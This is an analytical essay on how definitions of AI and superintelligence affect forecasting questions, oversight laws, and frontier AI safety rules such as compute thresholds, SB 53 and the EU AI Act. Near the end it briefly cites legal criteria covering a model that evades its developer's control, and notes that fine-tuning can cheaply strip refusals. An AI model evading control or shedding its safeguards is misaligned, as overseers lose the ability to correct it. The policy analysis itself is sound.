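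An experiment by Andrew Lampinen illustrates how a test can hide an ability. Earlier research had found that language models were worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where a verb has to agree with a noun many words earlier. But the people had received instructions and training and the models had not, so the comparison measured preparation as well as grammar. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they did better than the people had. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

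For a 2023 paper, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small neural network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. They found that it turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometry, which is not how any child learns to add. Yet the network had seen only about a third of the 12,769 possible sums and got practically all the others right, so it would be odd to say that it couldn't add.

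An unusual method is still a reason to test a program further. For example, a program that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when a cow is on a beach. The objection to the program is that it fails, not that its method is unusual, and a tester can look for such failures without knowing how people recognise cows.

Human tests can also make a machine look much better than it is. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of less than a thousand lines that took IQ tests. It used simple rules for common types of question, such as continuing a series of numbers, and could do nothing else. On several tests it scored close to the human average of 100. An IQ test is informative about people because those who do well on it also tend to do well at many other mental tasks, but there was no reason to expect this of the program.

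Rejecting the program for its lack of breadth is not the error that Millière and Rathkopf warn against, because the same objection would apply to a person who could continue number series but couldn't follow a conversation. Such narrowness does create a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapt tests developed for people, because a test that reveals a broad ability in a person may reveal only a trick in a machine. They reduce the risk by covering many narrow abilities and by treating success on any one set of questions as insufficient. They also recommend rephrasing questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. These measures don't fully replace the evidence that psychologists have for people, which comes from comparing large numbers of people's results.

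### How definitions move forecasts

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and for the "first general AI system". On 26 July 2026, its forecasters expected the weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other.

A weakly general system has to hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college admissions test and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger question requires a system to pass a longer and more hostile conversation test that includes images and sound, score highly on a broad set of exam questions, program well and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. Robots have generally improved more slowly than language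 models, so the robot requirement may account for much of the four-year gap.

Different people may have answered the two questions, which could explain some of the gap. But the forecasters used the same website at the same time and had access to the same news, so the definitions probably explain most of it. Headlines that AGI is "two years away" and "six years away" may therefore reflect the same beliefs about technology. Both questions also use particular tests as substitutes for general ability. Language models passed some of these tests years ago, so an accurate forecast depends on the remaining ones, including whether anyone will have a model play a video game from 1984.

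### "Super intelligence" as an official name

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI well beyond AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define it as an AI that far outperforms people at cognitive tasks in "virtually all domains of interest". No existing system clearly meets this definition. In September 2026, however, Donald Trump began to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

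The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their new documents. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, praises systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But its definition of "Super Intelligence" doesn't require this, because it reuses the federal definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15, which refers to "human-defined objectives". A camera that reads licence plates and recommends whom the police should stop therefore meets the order's definition, while a system that pursued its own goals might not.

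The White House's reason for replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" resembles the academic case against human-based definitions. According to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the old name implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence". But the new name depends even more on the comparison with humans, because a thing can only be "super" relative to something. Trump's own explanation to the United Nations was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

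On the same day, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which apparently does not define the term. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is one page long, and neither that article nor the detailed account in Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) mentions a definition. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", so a company can carry them out without deciding what super intelligence is. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that in December the companies were still carrying them out and planned to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year.

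In September 2026, members of Congress also introduced a bill that uses "superintelligence" in something closer to its older sense. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. The first criterion raises the usual questions about which fields and which humans. The second avoids them because it mentions people only as possible victims and doesn't depend on the system's intelligence. It would also cover a system that was worse than people at most things but very good at making pathogens. Officials may find it hard to prove that a system has such a capacity before the system uses it.

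American politicians therefore now use one word both for every AI system in federal law and for a kind of system that some of them want to ban. The confusion has had little legal effect so far, because an executive order cannot change a statute. But the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities the order praises, and Congress could adopt it. Arnold & Porter note that the order leaves unclear whether the proposal will be public, and that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* says the laws behind federal AI research and technical standards may change. If Congress replaced the existing definition with one that covered only systems that go beyond human intelligence, those laws could stop covering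 ordinary hiring software and plate readers.

Trump has meanwhile tried to extend the name beyond the government. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost analysis, and could be challenged as a violation of the constitutional right to free speech. Under such a rule, investors who know the older meaning might read "our super intelligence products" as a claim that the products outperform people at nearly everything, even if the company only sells software such as a spam filter.

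## Automated systems that definitions have left outside oversight

Public agencies use software to identify suspects, detect benefit fraud and grade pupils, and employers use it to screen job applicants. Whether anyone outside the organisation examines this software often depends on how a law or policy defines the systems it covers. In cases from New York, Seattle, California and Britain, software more often escaped outside oversight because the organisation using it decided for itself whether the definition applied, or because the definition covered only software that left people little say in the decision. Few of the gaps in oversight came from wording that compares machines with human minds.

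### New York's task force

In August 2017, James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test these systems. Two weeks later, journalists revealed that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases. City officials objected that publishing the code would create security risks and help people game the systems.

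According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history by critics of the city, negotiators then weakened the bill. One draft called for a public list of every automated decision system in use instead of the source code. The council dropped the list too, and in December voted 47 to 0 for a bill that only created a task force to make recommendations.

The resulting law, Local Law 49 of 2018, defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". It gave machine learning and AI as examples but did not require a system to use either. In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) repeated the objection that the definition, read literally, might include a simple spreadsheet formula. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad because a narrower one could exclude systems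 that deserved review. Others feared that agencies would spend their time on trivial tools. After many months, the members had not agreed on an alternative.

MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a task force member from outside government who thought that even a spreadsheet should be able to count as an automated system, depending on its context and purpose. This is sensible, because the same formula may total an office's stationery order or the points that decide which families get a home visit, and only the second use affects people's lives.

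O'Shaughnessy's account, in which the task force stalled over its definition, is incomplete. A coalition of outside advocates and experts agreed on a definition within weeks, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). Like-minded campaigners can agree more easily than a body that includes the police and other agencies whose software is under discussion. But the task force also lacked information. At a hearing in April 2019, almost a year after the mayor had appointed the members, the chairs admitted that they had not reviewed any of the systems the city used, and revealed that the city did not intend to produce a list of them.

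A week later, the AI Now Institute, which published Richardson's history and had a member on the task force, released its own chart of systems in use, compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart showed that people could name many of the relevant systems without first agreeing on a definition. The city gave task force members no such list, so they had to argue about the wording in the abstract and couldn't check whether a proposed definition covered the DNA software and left out the stationery order.

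The task force finally proposed criteria for ranking systems instead of a new definition. Agencies would consider whether a tool helps make a decision or is exploratory, whether it uses personal information or machine learning, how easily someone can explain it, and how seriously and permanently it can affect people's liberty or finances. They would examine the highest-priority tools first. But each agency would rank its own tools, following guidelines from a central office.

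New York now publishes an annual report on its algorithmic tools, and the city says the March 2026 edition documented a record number. The city still has no complete inventory, according to a state audit described in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The auditors were concerned that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary. Under laws passed in 2025, the city was supposed to have an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse these tools and handle public complaints. By August, it had budgeted for six positions but announced little else.

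### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City regulates private employers more strictly. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools". Employers who use one for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, breaks the definition into three elements in its presentation *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must contribute to an employment decision, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The first element is broad enough to include a simple points formula that a computer has fitted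 to past hiring data.

The department's rules make the last element much narrower. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

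Suppose two employers rent the same program to score applicants' CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, so the law applies and the employer needs an audit. The other gives all three equal weight and does not need one, although a biased score would harm applicants to both firms. The first employer could avoid the law by changing the percentages without changing the software. The percentages also may not reflect the score's actual influence, since a manager who has seen a low score may be harder to impress in the interview.

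*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded to the law. About five months after it took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for the required documents.

| Document | Employers who had posted it | Share of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | 18 | 5% |
| Notice to candidates | 13 | 3% |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no public audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may also have sent its notices by email or kept its audit results private. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count employers who comply but not those who don't.

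The 18 posted audits are also weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination that should be investigated further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and only requires employers to publish the figure. An employer with a bad result therefore has a strong reason to conclude that its tool is out of scope. The fine for not complying is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

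Enforcement has done little to correct this. The department waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know whether a tool has scored them or how much weight the score received. DLA Piper reports that the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When auditors called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

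Better wording would not have made officials read those 32 audits more carefully. Reviewing posted audits also can't uncover employers who wrongly decided that they didn't need one. The department has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could test such decisions. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively in general, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. It is not yet clear how much of that effort will go to hiring software.

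### Agencies that classify their own software

Some public employees in Seattle mistakenly did not regard licence-plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI, but these technologies were still examined. A 2017 city ordinance required departments to describe their surveillance technologies in public and obtain the council's approval, whether or not the technologies used AI. To apply it, an official only had to recognise that a camera recording number plates was a form of surveillance.

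Krafft and colleagues worried that, without a clear definition, such officials would not know which systems a later AI law covered. The Seattle employees may have based their idea of AI on comparisons with human intelligence, but they may equally have known the products by their purpose and never asked how the software worked.

A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to list the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies used or planned to use. It defined them as systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on housing, employment, health care or criminal justice. Because "assist" is not qualified by "substantially", this definition should cover more than New York's hiring law does. Yet in 2025, after surveying almost 200 agencies, the department reported that none of them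 used such a system.

The news site CalMatters pointed out that California's prisons used software to estimate how likely inmates were to reoffend. The state's unemployment agency had also used software to look for fraud in 2020, and stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which later proved legitimate. That software may no longer have been in use when the department carried out its survey, but the prison scores are hard to reconcile with an empty list. If staff consult a score when they make decisions about an inmate, the score assists them. The department most likely accepted what the agencies said about themselves, and an agency can avoid questions and further work by reporting no high-risk systems.

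### Exam grades in Britain

The algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 was much simpler than most AI products. In England, teachers ranked the pupils in each subject, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used the school's past results to decide how many would receive each grade, with some adjustment for the pupils' earlier attainment. As a simplified example, if a tenth of a school's chemistry pupils had earned the top grade in previous years, the two highest-ranked pupils in a class of 20 would receive it, and the third would not, even if she was brilliant. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days.

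Data protection law gives people special protection against significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2020, Ofqual maintained that its grading system made no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers ranked the pupils, but they did not decide how many would receive each grade. As with New York's hiring law, whether the rule applied to the software depended on how much of the decision people kept, and the organisation responsible for the software made that judgement.

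The algorithm received intense scrutiny anyway, because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Hiring software rejects people one at a time, and they seldom learn what it predicted about them. If a narrow definition leaves hiring tools outside oversight, the public can therefore do much less to make up for it.

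### Weapons that understand their orders

Britain's Ministry of Defence used to define an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The United States Department of Defense sets a much lower threshold, defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, so it arguably meets the American definition. It did not meet the British one because it cannot understand intent, and probably no weapon could when the ministry adopted that definition.

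British ministers could therefore say that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any, though this ruled out little of what worried other governments. In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It thought the difference limited Britain's part in international debates, and asked the government to change the wording by the end of the year. The government refused. The definition later fell out of use, but ministers did not replace it, and they declined to adopt an operational definition when another Lords committee recommended one in December 2023.

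The human standard clearly caused this gap, since people attribute understanding to one another but cannot easily test for it in a machine. The gap affected a political promise more than the review of particular weapons, because a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to review the legality of every new weapon, autonomous or not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI so that developers can learn from earlier failures. Its human-based definition of AI covers machines that perform functions people typically think of as requiring human intelligence, such as reasoning or recognising patterns, and does not require machine learning. One of its first entries concerns two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019.

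The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Engineers had written its rules, and it learned nothing from data. MCAS arguably counts as AI under the database's definition, because a human pilot needs skill and judgement to keep an aircraft from stalling. But it did little more than compare a reading with a limit, as a thermostat does, and the EU's definition would probably exclude it because people wrote its rules.

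It seems right to include the crashes in a database meant to prevent repeated mistakes. An irrelevant entry takes a reader a few minutes, and the failure of a program that acts on one faulty sensor could easily recur in a system that uses machine learning. But a researcher who counts entries to estimate the dangers of machine learning would have to leave the crashes out.

Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft without having to decide whether MCAS was AI. Congressional investigators found that Boeing staff had earlier been concerned about a different label. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a "new function" might lead to more demanding certification and training, so staff suggested describing it as a revision of an existing system.

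### Broad definitions and their costs

O'Shaughnessy recommends that regulators start with a broad definition and narrow it only when enforcement would otherwise be impractical, or when a rule concerns harms that only complex systems cause. He argues that people easily overlook the harm done by simple algorithms because the mathematics makes them look objective. Albert Fox Cahn, an early member of New York's task force, makes a similar point in Nonprofit Quarterly: "You don't need a multimillion-dollar natural-language model to make a dangerous system". The exam algorithm and MCAS both support the claim that simple systems can do harm.

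New York's task force never tried its definition on an actual list of the city's software, so the city's experience with spreadsheets, the usual evidence that broad definitions become unworkable, is weaker than it looks. The members who objected were still right that a broad definition is costly if every system that meets it has to undergo the same checks. Suppose a city has 1,000 software tools, of which 30 affect people's jobs, benefits or liberty. At $20,000 per audit, auditing them all would cost $20 million, mostly to examine harmless tools. If the city instead describes all 1,000 in a public list and audits only the 30, the audits cost $600,000.

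A broad definition is therefore workable for a cheap duty, such as listing a tool, and a narrower one can be used to decide which tools need an expensive audit. The task force's priority scheme is similar, but it would let the agencies choose their own 30 tools. Someone else has to be able to check that choice, and they can do so only if the other 970 are on the list.

### Wording and other causes

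To separate failures of wording from other failures, one can ask whether a different definition would have changed the outcome.

| Case | Who applied the wording | Would different wording have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's task force | The task force | Partly, but members also needed a list of systems |
| New York's hiring law | Employers | Partly, but enforcement was weak too |
| Seattle's surveillance tools | City employees | No, because the surveillance ordinance already applied |
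| California's inventory | State agencies | Probably not |
| Exam grades | Ofqual | Yes, if it had covered partly automated decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| Boeing's MCAS | Boeing | Probably not |

Only the weapons definition clearly failed because it used a human standard. The incident database's definition uses one too, but it is broad enough to include a program with a few hand-written rules. It covers machines that perform functions for which people need intelligence. The ministry's weapons definition required the machine itself to have a human-like mental ability, and a safety rule that applies only to machines with understanding may not cover any.

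The exam algorithm and New York's hiring law illustrate a different problem, which arises when a definition depends on how much people still decide. Definitions are worded this way because a person who can overrule a machine may catch its errors. But organizations can easily claim human involvement that outsiders would struggle to verify. An employer can add an interview, and an exam regulator can say that teachers were involved. A rule that applied whenever software influenced a significant decision would remove most of the incentive to make such claims. Regulators could still give credit for human review when deciding what safeguards the software needed.

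Changing the definition would still leave organisations to classify themselves. New York could require employers to publish a short statement when they consider their hiring software out of scope, naming the product and the weight they give its output. Officials could then compare statements from employers who rent the same product and investigate the unlikely ones. Some employers would lie or say nothing, but they would be breaking a clear duty, and a missing statement would be much easier to interpret than a missing audit is now.

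## How frontier AI safety rules decide which models count

The EU's definition of an AI system covers spam filters, as does the similar definition in California's law on frontier models (the most capable general models). Legislators who worry about engineered pathogens or large cyberattacks don't want their rules to cover spam filters, so they add a second test to the definition of AI. The test may depend on how much computation was used to train the model, the developer's revenue or the harm the model could do.

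California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, narrows its scope through three definitions. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines an AI model in nearly the same words the OECD uses for an AI system. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks, so a spam filter does not qualify. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that very few have reached.

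The definition of AI therefore has little effect on which models such a law covers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes its definition from a state act on digital voices and likenesses. Deleting the definition would very probably leave the same models in scope, because anything trained for general use with 10^26 operations is AI on almost any definition.

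### Thresholds of computing power

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Rules usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, so California's threshold is a thousand times the EU's lower one.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Applies from |
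|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text (an indicator) | None | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | None | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | January 2027 |
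| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many distinct tasks competently, which gives a company little to check. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not feasibly list the tasks, so it chose an indicator instead, set at 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training computation. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on a large amount of data. The Commission's *General FAQ* points out that the indicator can be wrong in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24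 FLOP.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares models with other models, and the European Commission expects the standard to rise as they improve. A threshold based on what people can do would not rise in this way. In principle, a model could meet the Act's standard in 2025 and fall below it in 2028, although it would still give the same help to someone making a weapon.

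A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so they may have to do this before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, but it has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 allows neither such challenges nor such designations. A foundation model above 10^26 counts regardless of how well it performs, and officials can only recommend that the legislature change the threshold.

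### Models near the thresholds

For many language models, the Commission gives an approximate formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training. The factor of 6 arises because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Commission applies the formula to two models that it does not name:

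Model A: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C: 6 × 0.6 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C but falls below the indicator of 10^23, because Model C was trained on about eleven times as many tokens. Model A would have reached the indicator with about 4.4 trillion tokens, a third more than it had. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure for Model C could be as low as 9.1 × 10^22, which is also below the indicator.

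One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. Suppose a company trains a model on 32,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. After 90 days the total is 9.95 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. After 91 days it is 1.006 × 10^26 and the model counts, although one more day of training is unlikely to make it dangerous. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if the company stopped on day 90, a small update months later could still take the model over the threshold.

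The choice of which compute to count can affect a model's total more than a day's training does. If a developer privately generates 100 samples of text and trains a model on the best ten, the EU's count for the 10^25 threshold includes the compute used to generate all 100. But in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger "parent", the count leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Suppose training the parent took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generating text with it took 10^24, and training the smaller model on that text took 4 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although it may have acquired many of its parent's abilities.

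The Commission also leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments that lead to a better training method. This assumes that the researchers are people. If an AI system ran the same experiments and improved the method itself, the exclusion would not clearly apply, and the compute might count under the Commission's general rule that providers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

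Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so the indicator is a poor guide to changes that remove safeguards.

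### Revenue and spending

SB 53 divides developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", defined as one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois uses the same revenue test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, but went further by requiring an annual independent audit.

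New York first used different tests from California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. It defined a large developer as one that had spent over $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. The March 2026 amendments replaced these spending tests with California's thresholds for models and revenue.

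The original Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model. The New York State Senate's text of that version described distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The amendment removed this clause, which addressed the main way to get an advanced model's abilities with less compute, though it made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states.

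Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors and trains a frontier model before it sells anything is not a large frontier developer, so it needs no catastrophic-risk framework in California and no audit in Illinois. New York's original spending test would have covered it. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a company whose revenue grows from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 would not become a large developer until 2029.

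The models that a fixed threshold covers also change as chips get cheaper. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs less, so New York's $100 million test would gradually have stopped covering such models. A compute threshold covers more models because more companies can reach it, and 10^26 operations may be an ordinary amount of training by 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

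In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Under this bill too, a developer's duties would depend on its size.

### What compute avoids and what it misses

A compute threshold requires no comparison with human intelligence. Nobody has to decide whether a person would need intelligence for a task, which people to test, or what counts as understanding. A company can also work out whether the rules will cover a model before the model exists. Under a capability test, it would have to wait until there was a model to test or rely on a forecast.

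To keep these advantages, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with a preference for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer does the counting. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can make a useful estimate, but probably not one precise enough to settle a case near the threshold.

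Efficient models are a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds, because a developer with better data or algorithms can match an older model's abilities with less training. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The Commission can designate such a model in the EU, but the California legislature would have to pass another law to cover one.

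Training compute also doesn't reflect most gains that come from how people use a model after training. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed so much because of the software around the model. A model may also do better with more time to work on a problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. Running 10,000 copies of a model as cooperating agents takes no more training compute than running one, but the group may be able to attack many targets at once.

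These gaps do less damage if compute only determines who has to examine a model, because the examination itself can cover tools, working time and groups of agents. SB 53 takes this approach by using compute and revenue to determine which companies must write a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities. The approach does not cover an efficient model that never reaches the compute threshold, because the law then doesn't require anyone to look for those capabilities.

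### Danger measured against people

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds measure harm directly. But the model must also do one of the following, each of which refers to people in another role.

| What the model does | Role of people |
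|---|---|
| Gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Standard for the help |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight | Absent overseers, and standard for the acts |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | Controllers |

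The clause on crimes has the same conditional form as Minsky's definition, and it spares a court from deciding whether a machine can commit murder, but it does not specify the imagined person's state of mind. Suppose a model that controls a dam opens the gates and drowns 60 people. The court has to choose whether to compare the model with someone who opened them in order to kill, which would be murder, or with someone who misread a gauge, which would not. New York's original bill referred to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", which makes the difficulty clearer but does not resolve it.

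The companies' own danger thresholds are more detailed. OpenAI's thresholds below come from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's come from the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

| Company and field | What crosses the threshold | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry ("High") | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat | Recipients of help |
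| OpenAI, cybersecurity ("Critical") | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention | Absent operators |
| OpenAI, self-improvement ("High") | An effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Standard for the benefit |
| Anthropic, weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons of mass destruction | Recipients of help |
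| Anthropic, AI research | Full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | Workers to replace |

Lack of skill is one of the things that keep most people from making such weapons, so it makes sense to compare how often novices succeed with and without a model. Researchers can give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary tools, then set both groups a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. If 15 of 50 succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it, the model has tripled the success rate. The result depends on which novices take part and which tools the second group uses. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021 as its fixed baseline. If it compared each new model with the previous one instead, a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

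Job automation is a less reliable measure than research speed. Suppose a model does nine tenths of a researcher's work almost instantly but cannot do the rest. The researcher finishes in a tenth of the time, so research could go up to ten times as fast. This model would meet a threshold based on the speed of research without meeting one for full automation. Anthropic had a separate, higher threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. OpenAI's comparison with an assistant for every researcher is also closer to a measure of speed, though someone must judge how much such an assistant would help.

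Thresholds based on human roles may also miss abilities that no person has, such as making 10,000 copies of oneself overnight. A group of copies of a model, each no better than a beginner, might find a flaw in a power grid's software by trying far more possibilities than any team of people could. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold would cover this case because it depends on what the model finds and exploits, and it refers to people only to specify that the model doesn't need human operators. Measuring harm directly is difficult, however, because testers need realistic targets and cannot safely let an attack run its course.

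### China's rules on human-like services

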